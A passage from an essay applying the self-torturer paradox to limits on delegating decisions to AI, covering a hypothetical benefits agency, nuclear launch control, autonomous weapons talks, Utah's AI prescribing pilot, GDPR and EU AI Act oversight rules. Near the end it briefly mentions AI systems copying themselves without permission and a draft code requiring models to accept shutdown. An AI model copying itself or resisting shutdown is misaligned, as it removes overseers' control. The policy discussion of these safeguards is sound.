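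Ignoring small differences can produce a loop of preferences. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants. Xavier gets 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Yolanda gets 3 and 4, and Zoe gets 4 and 2. The employer thinks intelligence matters more but ignores a one-point difference in it. Xavier therefore beats Yolanda and Yolanda beats Zoe on experience, but Zoe beats Xavier on intelligence.

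The self-torturer ignores pain whenever he compares neighbouring settings, then finds that pain decides the comparison between the first and the last. Directors ignore staffing in the same way when they compare 41% with 40%. Because staffing looks about the same at both levels, they consider only the million dollars and never ask whether the money is worth the officers they would lose.

Ignoring small differences is often a sensible way to save effort, but it goes wrong over a long series in which those differences add up. When Tversky told the people in his experiments that their choices formed a loop, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

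To correct the mistake, Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest comparing widely spaced settings with a fixed baseline. Suppose that someone at 0 would need $60,000 to be as well off as at setting 11, but would pay $50,000 to avoid setting 749. Then 11 is better than 749. This method gives every setting a number, so the ranking can't form a loop. The person can check the ranking by comparing 11 with 749 directly, or by starting again from a different baseline, such as 1,000. If the answers conflict, they have to decide which comparison they trust more.

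If the agency's directors tried this, they would have to give up part of what they believed. They were sure that a jump of up to 30 steps was worth the money wherever it started, and that a jump of 40 was not. But if going from 0% to 20% is an improvement, and so is going from 20% to 40%, then on the standard view 40% must be better than 0%. The natural belief to give up is that the starting point makes no difference, since 20 steps' worth of officers matter more to an agency that has already lost many.

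Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer is making this sort of mistake. People can usually correct such biases once they see the loop, but someone who fully understands the self-torturer's loop may still not know which preference to change. They add that a mental shortcut can give a wrong answer only if there is a right one, and the self-torturer's preferences are supposed to settle which trades are right for him. This second objection is weaker in an agency's case, because the number of claims it gets wrong is a matter of fact.

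### A peak at setting 10

Elson puts figures on the standard reply. In his model, each step brings money worth 5 units, and the total badness of the pain grows by about a third with each step:

net value at setting n = 5n − 1.3312ⁿ

| Setting | Value of money so far | Badness of pain | Net value | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 | 3.27 |
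| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 5.79 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 | 24.2 |

The tenth step does about 4.35 units of harm and brings 5 units of benefit, so the self-torturer should take it. The eleventh does about 5.79 units of harm, so he should stop at 10. At 16 he would rather be back at 0. Elson chose the figures for convenience, but other curves would have a similar shape if the early steps did more good than harm and the total eventually turned negative.

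A small mistake near the peak makes little difference. Stopping at 9 or 11 loses less than one unit out of 32.5, but going on to 15 loses almost everything.

Real preferences aren't this exact, so Elson also describes a vague version in which the peak spreads over a zone. Every step below the zone clearly improves things, and every step above it clearly makes them worse. Within the zone, nobody can say whether a given setting is the peak. The claim that the next step always improves things is then false somewhere in the zone, even though nobody can say where.

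He compares this with the paradox of the heap. Most philosophers reject the tempting claim that removing one grain of sand can never turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, because anyone who accepts it will end up calling five grains a heap. Some think there is an exact boundary that we don't know, and others think there is no fact about which grain makes the difference.

Elson's example of the shepherd John shows how a claim like this can be true almost everywhere and still lead to failure. John would rather watch television, but he has ten hours of daylight to build a cairn of exactly 15 stones, and each stone takes half an hour. Waiting another half hour is the better choice at every point except one, when he has exactly seven and a half hours left. So he should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. If he doesn't know exactly how many stones make a cairn, he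 won't know when to start, but he still can't conclude that he should always wait.

Where in the zone should the self-torturer stop? If there is an exact peak but he can't know where it is, he is choosing under ignorance. If there is no fact about where the peak is, no setting in the zone is definitely better than another, and Elson thinks he should just pick one. Any setting outside the zone would definitely be worse than some setting inside it.

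This zone looks much like Tenenbaum and Raffman's acceptable range, but Elson's model gives clearer advice to someone who has gone too far. If John has left it too late to finish his cairn, he should go back to his television, because half a cairn is worth nothing to him. The self-torturer should stop at once, because more pain is always worse. The accounts of White and of Tenenbaum and Raffman gave an agency at 70% little help. If each further loss of officers does more harm than the last, Elson's model gives the agency a good reason to stop immediately. But if so few officers remain that they can't correct anything, they are worth nothing, like half a cairn, and the agency should let them go and take the money.

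Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, denies that Quinn's argument is a version of the heap paradox. With a heap, one can reject the claim that a single grain never matters, but Asgeirsson says the corresponding claim in Quinn's case follows from how Quinn sets up the story. If that is right, Elson has to reject the story and hold that no rational person could have the preferences it describes. That position is harder to defend about a person's attitude to their own pain than about a board that has never added up its own errors.

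### The smoker and the single offer

Tenenbaum and Raffman think standard theory also gives the wrong answer when nothing changes from step to step. In their example, a smoker enjoys every cigarette equally, and each carries the same independent risk of cancer. Since she always faces the same trade-off, standard theory allows her to smoke every cigarette or none, but not to smoke a few and then quit. Tenenbaum and Raffman think quitting after a few is plainly reasonable. Standard theory likewise allows a parent to skip the child seat on one short trip only if they would skip it on every similar trip.

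A defender of standard theory can accept that she should never start, as Chappell concludes about the euphoria dial. That conclusion isn't absurd, but it means standard theory can't support every limit that people find sensible.

In an earlier version of the agency, each step had a 1% chance of permanently destroying its ability to correct decisions. If that ability is worth $200 million a year, each step has an expected loss of $2 million and saves only $1 million, so the directors should refuse the first one. If it is worth $50 million, they should take all 100. They have no reason to stop after 30 steps in either case. To justify a limit in the middle, they would need another reason, such as evidence that the risk rises as they take more steps.

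The other objection involves a single offer, like Barry's injection. In Budolfson's version, a technician starts you at your best setting and offers you $10,000 to go up by one. There will be no further offers, and you know that accepting will leave you slightly worse off overall. It still seems reasonable to accept, since $10,000 is a significant sum for an insignificant increase in pain. If so, it could be rational to prefer the next setting every time even though one setting is best.

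One might defend accepting the next step by saying that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in one respect and not significantly worse in any other. Budolfson notes that many people will reject this principle because applying it repeatedly leads to setting 1,000. He asks Andreou whether she relies on it or explains in some other way why it is always rational to prefer the next step. He also sees a possible conflict with her view that it is inadvisable to choose an option one knows to be worse, but she argues that there is no real conflict.

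In Elson's model, accepting the offer would lose about 0.8 units out of 32.5. Defenders of standard theory can say that our intuition about the single offer is wrong by only about 2%, which would be easy to miss. That seems a fair reply to Budolfson's case. It is less convincing for Barry, whose pain could be well past the best point.

### A limit as an estimate

On the standard view, a limit on delegating decisions to AI is an estimate of the best stopping point. Suppose that automating s% of claims saves the agency s million dollars a year, and that auditors put the annual harm from wrong decisions and lost skill at s²/60 million dollars. Then 30% is best, with a net gain of $15 million a year. At 60% the net gain is zero, and at 100% the agency is about $67 million a year worse off than if it automated none.

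The finance ministry's official wants to know why the limit isn't 31%. One answer is that moving it there would cost about $17,000 a year, but nobody can measure the harm that precisely. If the true harm is 20% greater than the estimate, the best level is 25%. If it is 20% smaller, the best level is 37.5%. There is a reason to keep the limit within that range, but choosing exactly 30% is arbitrary.

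The agency could narrow the zone by collecting better evidence. For example, it could automate 25% of claims in one region and 35% in another, then have officers recheck a random sample from each. It could also switch the system off for a week to see whether the remaining officers cope.

However, an audit can't determine how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a dollar saved. On the same evidence, the best level is 60% if the harm is weighted half as heavily as the directors weight it, as the ministry might prefer, and 15% if it is weighted twice as heavily, as a claimants' group might. These differences are much larger than the measurement error, and a board that calls its limit an estimate may hide them.

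The figures do make the single offer less puzzling. The second agency had automated nothing but had lost as many officers as the first would lose by step 40. If automating 1% of its claims would do as much harm as the first agency's forty-first step, about $1.35 million a year, it should turn down a saving of $1 million, even if it will never get another offer. Non-segmentation, the principle that any single step is acceptable in isolation, seems compelling for Barry but much less so for an institution that can put a believable figure on the harm.

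### Going on until the harm shows

Budolfson thinks telling the self-torturer to stop near the best setting does little good, because the self-torturer won't know where it is. Trying a setting for an hour doesn't show him what living with that pain for years is like, or what the money will mean to him by then. For the same reason, Budolfson thinks the self-torturer can't make a wise plan at the start to stop at a particular setting. Budolfson's advice is to go up one setting at a time "until one can tell that one is past the optimal point", and then stop.

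He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day you can stop or stay in. If you stay in on day n, you win $10,000 if the number is greater than n, and otherwise you lose $100. You should stay in until you lose, because finding out that you have gone too far costs only $100.

The advice changes if going too far loses you $5 million instead of $100. If you are still winning on day n, the secret number could be any of the 1,001 − n numbers from n to 1,000, and only one of them makes you lose that day. Staying in is worth it only if (1,000 − n) × $10,000 is more than $5 million, so you should stop at about day 500, even though you haven't lost yet.

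Delay makes the problem worse. Suppose the agency takes one step a month and wrong decisions are discovered two years later, when appeals are decided. The thirty-first step is the first that does more harm than good, but by the time the directors find out, the agency is at about 55% and has lost more than two-thirds of its $15 million gain. If the delay is three years, it reaches about 67% and is worse off than if it had never started. It can't simply go back, because the officers have left.

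Slowing down would help. At one step a year with a two-year delay, the agency would stop at about 33%, which would cost it only about $150,000 a year more than stopping at 30%. But getting there would take three decades, and the agency's evidence would come from AI systems the supplier had long since replaced. It would be more practical to move quickly through the clearly safe levels and take each step in the doubtful zone only once the results of the previous step are in.

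Even that assumes that the harm shows up. Experienced officers are most valuable when the supplier withdraws or the system starts to make a new kind of mistake, and years may pass without either. The self-torturer can at least tell from his pain that he has gone too far, but the agency relies on its officers to spot errors, so each step leaves it with fewer people who could tell the directors to stop.

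Budolfson also uses his advice against Andreou, who lets the self-torturer stop anywhere in the best available category. Budolfson argues that stopping near the category's lower edge may be irrational, because the self-torturer is still becoming better off there and can't yet know that he has reached the category. But for an agency whose mistakes surface late, stopping early is an inexpensive protection against error. On the figures above, an agency that stops at 20% gives up about $1.7 million a year compared with the best level, but it keeps the officers it would need if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

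## Where existing rules reserve decisions for people

Lawmakers who limit AI rarely work from an estimate like the benefits agency's. Some name a kind of decision that only a person may make, called a reserved decision. Others set a numerical limit, or require a human act, such as an approval, before an AI output takes effect. The agency could have its officers decide every refusal of benefit, decide 70% of claims regardless of type, or sign every decision the AI system drafts.

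Nobody can tell the finance ministry's official why the limit is 30% rather than 31%. But if he asks why officers decide refusals and not awards, the directors can say that a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong award costs public money. A limit based on the kind of decision can therefore have a reason for exactly where it falls, provided the kinds are clearly defined.

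### Launching a nuclear weapon

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He also said that neither country had been about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). The line was easy to draw because both governments were still at setting 0 and had little incentive to move to setting 1.

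There is good reason to let only people decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The decision is irreversible, could kill millions of people, and comes up so rarely that giving it to AI would save almost no labour. It is also clearly distinct from other decisions, since a launch order isn't a small increase in something the government was already doing.

The word "nuclear" is the more arbitrary part. The smallest nuclear weapons overlap in power with the largest conventional ones, and Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the distinction rests largely on a tradition of treating them as different. But that tradition makes the line easy to recognise, and nobody proposes replacing the line with a limit in tonnes of explosive.

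The steps before a launch are harder to divide between people and AI. AI could sort satellite data, judge whether an attack is real, rank the possible responses and draft the order, while the president would still make the decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the commitments of seven nuclear-armed states and shows how much their wording varies.

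Congress has its own version in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included a stronger version in the draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished in June 2026.

| Date | Source of the wording | Part of the process that people must control |
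|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, UK and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision |
| November 2024 | US and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions |
| May 2026 | Trump administration | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions |
| June 2026 | Senate committee draft | The "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" |

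Suppose a president received a missile warning from an AI system whose reasoning no person had checked. This might break the 2022 commitment, which covers what informs the decision to launch, but it would not break the US-China statement. A government could gradually delegate nearly every step before a launch to AI and still truthfully say that a person makes the decision.

Section 1638 protects human action at the end of the process, but it also endorses the careful use of AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Its stated policy is that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, but it contains no ban or penalty. The Senate committee's draft would flatly prohibit AI from making the launch decision. It does not cover nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar AI from that too. The draft was still a proposal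 in the autumn, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act.

Checking compliance is the weakest part of all these commitments. The Arms Control Association notes that the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions of what AI may do in nuclear operations, and that the major ones aren't discussing how to enforce the principle. Outsiders mostly have to trust what each government says about its own compliance.

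The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), a summary of Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill from her office, argues that militaries must keep some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". If so, the limit should hold even if AI becomes better than people at making those decisions. The summary adds that such decisions are too risky for machines, which is a weaker argument because a machine that made fewer mistakes would lower the risk. Its claim that a launch decision belongs solely to the commander in chief is stronger because, like Schauer's claim about the minimum age for senators, it concerns who has the authority to decide and doesn't depend on who decides best.

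### Choosing whom to attack

Selecting and attacking a human target looks like an equally clear kind of decision, but no treaty reserves it for people. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate such a treaty. They could work from a final report on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript.

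The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block one. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new mandate asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may impose no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise reported no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, and *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) described humanitarian groups' warnings that military AI is moving far faster than the diplomats.

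Delegates also disagreed about what the line should be. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that at a meeting early in the year, some noticed that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Russia has opposed putting either idea into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. Whatever its motives, Russia is right that the phrases are standards and not bright-line rules.

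A Pentagon directive has for years required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who explains that this doesn't require a person to control the weapon manually. A person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

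That allows a series of small steps like the self-torturer's. Suppose a commander approves a weapon for ten minutes against one column of tanks. Eleven minutes would hardly differ. If small extensions continue until the approval covers a month and a whole province, a person has still decided to deploy the weapon, but it is hard to believe that a person is still judging each use of force.

Senior officials check compliance by reviewing a weapon before its formal development and again before its use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver in writing within 30 days, including the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but a missed deadline is much easier to spot than an inappropriate level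 of judgement.

The Senate draft for 2027 keeps the standard. Alongside its flat ban on AI launch decisions, it would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The two rules probably differ because of what the military wants to delegate. Few people want AI to launch nuclear weapons, so a flat ban on that gives up little. But the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, which a flat ban on AI lethal force would prevent. The draft does tie the standard to features an inspector could look for, including a way for operators to stop the system and records of how it selected its targets.

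### Utah's first 500 patients

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health may issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, sets out how oversight loosens:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | Approves every prescription |
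| 101st to 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

These are bright-line rules, so anyone with the patient records can tell whether they were followed. The order of the stages is also well reasoned, because the closest checks come where the state knows least.

The numbers are reasonable only as rough sizes. If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, and would have caught one, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, that limit falls to about 0.6%. The state therefore learns much more from 500 patients than from 100, but extending the first stage to 101 patients would have lowered the limit only from 2.95% to 2.92%. Even among 500 patients, a mistake that harms one in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not showing up.

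These numbers set the pace at which physicians withdraw, so they do for Utah roughly what a fixed schedule of steps would do for the benefits agency. They don't limit how much the system may prescribe or stop delegation at any particular level. The 100th patient is a point at which physicians withdraw further, so it isn't a limit on AI. This isn't a criticism of the pilot, whose purpose is to find out whether the system is safe.

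The pilot does have a limit by kind, since the AI system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The list is easy to check, and a pharmacist would immediately notice a prescription for anything else. But officials could also expand it one drug at a time. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications. If officials added a second acne drug, then a third, they could defend each addition by pointing to its similarity to the last, just as the finance ministry official argues about percentages. Limits by kind resist this only when the next kind is noticeably different, as an oral drug is from a cream.

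A threshold can also be based on the wrong measure. Under the US defence act for 2026, the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its "major" AI systems, and a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in the highest-stakes uses, might have few users. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do, so no choice of threshold would fix the problem.

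The agency's 30% limit has some of the same weakness. The agency could keep to the limit for years while giving the AI system harder and harder claims, until officers decided 70% of all claims but almost none of those that need their skill.

### Putting a person in the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Data protection authorities and courts check compliance, usually after somebody complains.

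The rule is meant to protect people from serious decisions that no human being has considered. The word "solely" limits it to decisions in which no person takes part. That threshold looks natural, but a company could try to avoid the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve" on everything. European regulators anticipated this in guidance that requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance has turned part of a bright-line rule into a standard, though how often reviewers meet it in practice is an empirical question.

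In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union similarly held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A person who had been refused a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the data behind its score. SCHUFA could argue that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had accepted this, Article 22 might have protected nobody, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could have said that an employee did.

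According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan, so this case clearly involved strong reliance. But "strongly" is vague, and no percentage of cases marks where strong reliance ends. The ruling closed an obvious loophole but made the rule harder to check. That was probably a good tradeoff, because even a clear rule is of little use if any company can escape it with a mouse click.

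The European Commission proposed another change to Article 22 in November 2025. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, which would settle an argument about the word "necessary" in favour of automation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, which includes being able to override or stop them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must also separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

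An auditor can check a log for two names and two times much more easily than for "effective oversight". Requiring two people instead of one also helps if they work separately, because the second may catch a match that the first wrongly confirmed. The rule stops at two mainly because of the cost of a third. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

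Under the Act, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A start date is as arbitrary as any other number in a law, and a delay is easy to propose because it leaves the wording of the protection unchanged.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to the rule the benefits agency might adopt for refusals. It covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. A software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

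The law covers delaying and modifying care as well as denying it. If it covered only denials, an insurer could let its software approve ten sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor had asked for thirty, or leave a request pending until the patient gave up. The law deliberately focuses mainly on software that withholds care, since the insurer already has a financial reason not to approve too much.

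State regulators can inspect the software. Perhaps more usefully, California law requires an insurer that denies a request to give the treating provider the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The provider, who has an interest in the outcome, can then call and ask who made the decision.

### Red lines without a measure

Campaigners often want limits that would apply everywhere. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched around the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on AI uses and behaviours that pose unacceptable risks. Stuart Russell and other members of a World Economic Forum council had supported the idea earlier. In the Forum's *AI red lines*, they argue that a good red line is clear, applies everywhere, and prohibits something people already find obviously unacceptable.

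A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission does well by that test. A ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction does less well, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the person asking already knows. The agency's 30% limit would fail because, although it is clear, nothing about 31% is obviously unacceptable. That seems a good reason not to call the limit a red line, but not a reason to abandon it. The public outrage that protects a ban on AI nuclear launches won't protect a percentage, so the agency would need another way to defend its limit.

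In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries tried to make red lines for AI more precise in a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law held that year in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises their ideas, which were not a consensus. Several would reserve decisions for people by preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons, selecting human targets without meaningful human control, or deciding criminal sanctions. For power grids and other critical infrastructure, the experts discussed letting AI recommend actions but requiring human intervention to execute them.

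Participants had the most trouble with AI that improves AI. They noted that this has already begun and happens continuously, so any limit would be arbitrary and people would dispute it on technical and political grounds. Arbitrariness alone is no reason to go without a limit. The disputes are a more serious problem, because governments can't recognise a limit until they agree on a number.

The session's proposals for measuring risk don't establish where the limits should be. One was to set capability milestones that would automatically trigger stricter rules, but the participants left the milestones undefined. Another was to run controlled studies comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone, for example to measure how much a system increases someone's ability to manipulate others. Such a study might show a 20% increase but, like an audit of the benefits agency, it couldn't determine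 how much is too much. It would mainly make a threshold easier to enforce once someone had chosen it.

Participants also worried that some governments, citing national security and the race with rivals, would claim that superficial human oversight satisfied a red line. That claim would be hard to disprove, since an inspector can see that a person approved a strike but not whether the person thought about it.

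Companies can write such rules for their own systems. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

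Ranking human control first, rather than weighing it against other factors, prevents a series of small trades, because no gain in capability can justify even a slight loss of control. This works only while everyone agrees on whether a given change reduces human control, and a developer who judges one update at a time can miss the loss as easily as the agency's directors can. The duty to accept shutdown is easier to test, because a tester can order a shutdown and observe the result. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

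### Changing a rule without rewriting it

The finance ministry's official can weaken the benefits agency's limit without persuading the agency to repeal it. He can suggest a slightly looser reading, and then another. The rules differ a good deal in how easily someone could do this and in who would find out.

| Rule | A small reinterpretation | Who would be likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | AI prepares a little more of what the president sees | Almost nobody outside government |
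| "Appropriate" human judgement over force | One approval covers a slightly longer mission | Few people, mostly in the military |
| Utah's first 100 patients | The count carries on after a major software update | The state, if it asks about updates |
| No "solely" automated decisions | An employee approves nearly every output | A rejected applicant, perhaps after a lawsuit |
| Two people confirm a biometric match | The second person sees the first one's answer | An auditor who watches them work |
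| No AI denials of care | The software asks for more documents instead of refusing | The patient and the doctor, within days |

Numerical limits are among the easiest to recognise, and outsiders can enforce them if they can see the records. But they are hard to defend when someone openly proposes a small increase, because going from 30% to 31% sounds like more of the same. Limits on kinds of decision hold up better against such proposals, because letting AI refuse benefits for the first time sounds like a change. A required human act, such as signing a form, is the easiest limit to reduce to a formality, because people can stop exercising judgement and keep signing without any visible change.

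The nuclear line is the easiest to recognise. It is very hard to cross without anyone in government realising, but much easier to approach unnoticed. For everyday decisions, the California rule looks stronger than the others because it applies to an event that someone outside the institution experiences and has good reason to complain about. Its drafters also named the most likely substitutes for a denial, though they can't have thought of them all.

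If the benefits agency copied the rule, officers would make every decision to refuse, reduce or delay a benefit, and the AI system could only award a claim in full or pass it to an officer. The rule contains no percentage for the official to raise by one point. He could try to automate more claims by making the system more generous. But if the agency decides a million claims a year, each 1% it automates is 10,000 claims, so the $1 million saving is $100 a claim. A wrong award could easily cost the ministry more than that.

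## Whether an institution can bind itself as a person can

The self-torturer who plans to stop at 300 is still the same person when he gets there, and no rival gains if he stops. The benefits agency's limit of 30% will probably outlast the directors who set it, and a company that keeps to a similar limit may lose business to a competitor. So a good reason for a person to keep to a stopping point might be a poor one for an institution.

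The political theorist Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the comparison between self-binding by people and by institutions famous. Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears. This is precommitment, which means acting now to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Elster suggested that democracies do something similar when they hold periodic elections or make their central banks independent. The comparison is much older than his book. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard even the king if he commands something unlawful.

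### Binding oneself and binding others

Elster came to think he had taken the comparison between people and institutions too seriously. In *Ulises revisitado*, he credits this change of mind to a remark by his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls the remark extreme, but probably nearer the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding.

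His first example comes from the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within 30,000 toises (about 59 kilometres) of the legislature without its permission. The constituent assembly that wrote it remembered that Louis XVI had massed troops around Versailles in 1789, while the assembly was meeting there. The distance is as arbitrary as the agency's 30%, but the rule restricted only the king, who had no say in it.

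A majority can also bind its successors for its own benefit. Suppose 51% of a constitution's authors favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon. They can write those rights into the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to change them. Directors who dislike AI could entrench limits on its use in the same way just before they retire, and they would bear none of the consequences.

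Elster does find some real cases of self-binding. In 1989–90 Hungary's constituent assembly created a court that could strike down parliament's laws. In 1992 the Czech parliament barred the government, which depended on parliament's own majority, from running the central bank. By that standard, the agency's directors bind themselves if they adopt the limit at 20% and are still in office at 30%, when they have to turn down savings they would like to announce.

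Elster also doubts that a society can bind itself as a person can, because nothing outside it can hold it to its decisions, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. A person who inherits money can lock it up for a year in a certificate that the bank won't cash early. The agency is better placed than a whole society, because a legislature or a court can hold it to a limit. But the philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that a drinker who gives a friend his car keys is relying on the friend's judgement. An agency would likewise be relying on the judgement of whoever enforced its limit, and the finance ministry would be the wrong choice.

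Binding an institution too tightly can also backfire. Alexis de Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, compared his compatriots to lunatics who should not be tied up because the restraint might enrage them. Some countries rely on delay instead. Sweden requires two successive parliaments to pass a constitutional amendment, and the agency could require two successive boards to approve any increase in its limit.

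A new director who objects to obeying a number chosen by people who have left still has some reason to like the limit. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, discusses the same objection to giving a constitution ratified two centuries ago so much power over people today. In the agency's case, however, crossing the limit would bind later boards more tightly than keeping it. If this board stops at 30%, the next one can still go to 60%, but getting back from 60% to 30% would take years.

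### A plan the successor did not make

Quinn's principle applies to planners who foresaw the later facts, but a director who joins the board at 30% wasn't there to foresee them. One could reply that the agency is the planner and that its minutes show what it foresaw. If she acts for the agency, she can't treat the official's million dollars as unforeseen.

That seems right about the official's argument, but Quinn's principle is too strong if it means that only new information can justify a change. Suppose voters elect a government that promised cheaper services and wants a limit of 35%. It may know nothing the old board didn't, yet most people would think it entitled to change the policy. An individual planner never has to consider this, because nobody can elect someone else to run his life.

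Bratman's no-regret condition has a different problem. The drinker who resolves to have one glass of wine is the one who would regret a second, but the director who approves step 31 may have retired before anyone regrets it. The people running the agency at 60% may not regret it if they joined an automated agency and never worked with experienced officers. Bratman's condition would then give today's director no reason to stop, even though the agency had lost the people who could have told its new directors what was missing.

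She could consider the claimants' regret instead. That is probably a better test for a public body, but it changes the argument, because she would then be keeping to the limit out of a duty to other people. Bratman was explaining how a person's plans can have authority over that same person later.

Rothwell, in *Ulysses Rebound*, challenges an assumption behind much of this debate, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If Rothwell is right, the new director can be committed to the 30% limit without having chosen it. That would answer the complaint that the limit isn't hers, though the director could still ask what is good about honouring it.

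One answer is that other people have relied on the limit. Some of the agency's trainees took it as a promise of work and chose a career that takes years to learn. If the board breaks that promise, it will have more trouble recruiting the next group. This gives the new director a reason to keep to the limit, regardless of who set it, that the self-torturer lacks.

### Whether one step leads to the rest

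Tenenbaum and Raffman deny Bratman's prediction that a rational person who passes the first stopping point will continue to the end. A defender of Bratman could say that any reason to stop at 26 was already a reason to stop at 25, so if that reason wasn't good enough at 25, it won't be good enough later. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this assumes a bad series must contain a bad step, which they reject.

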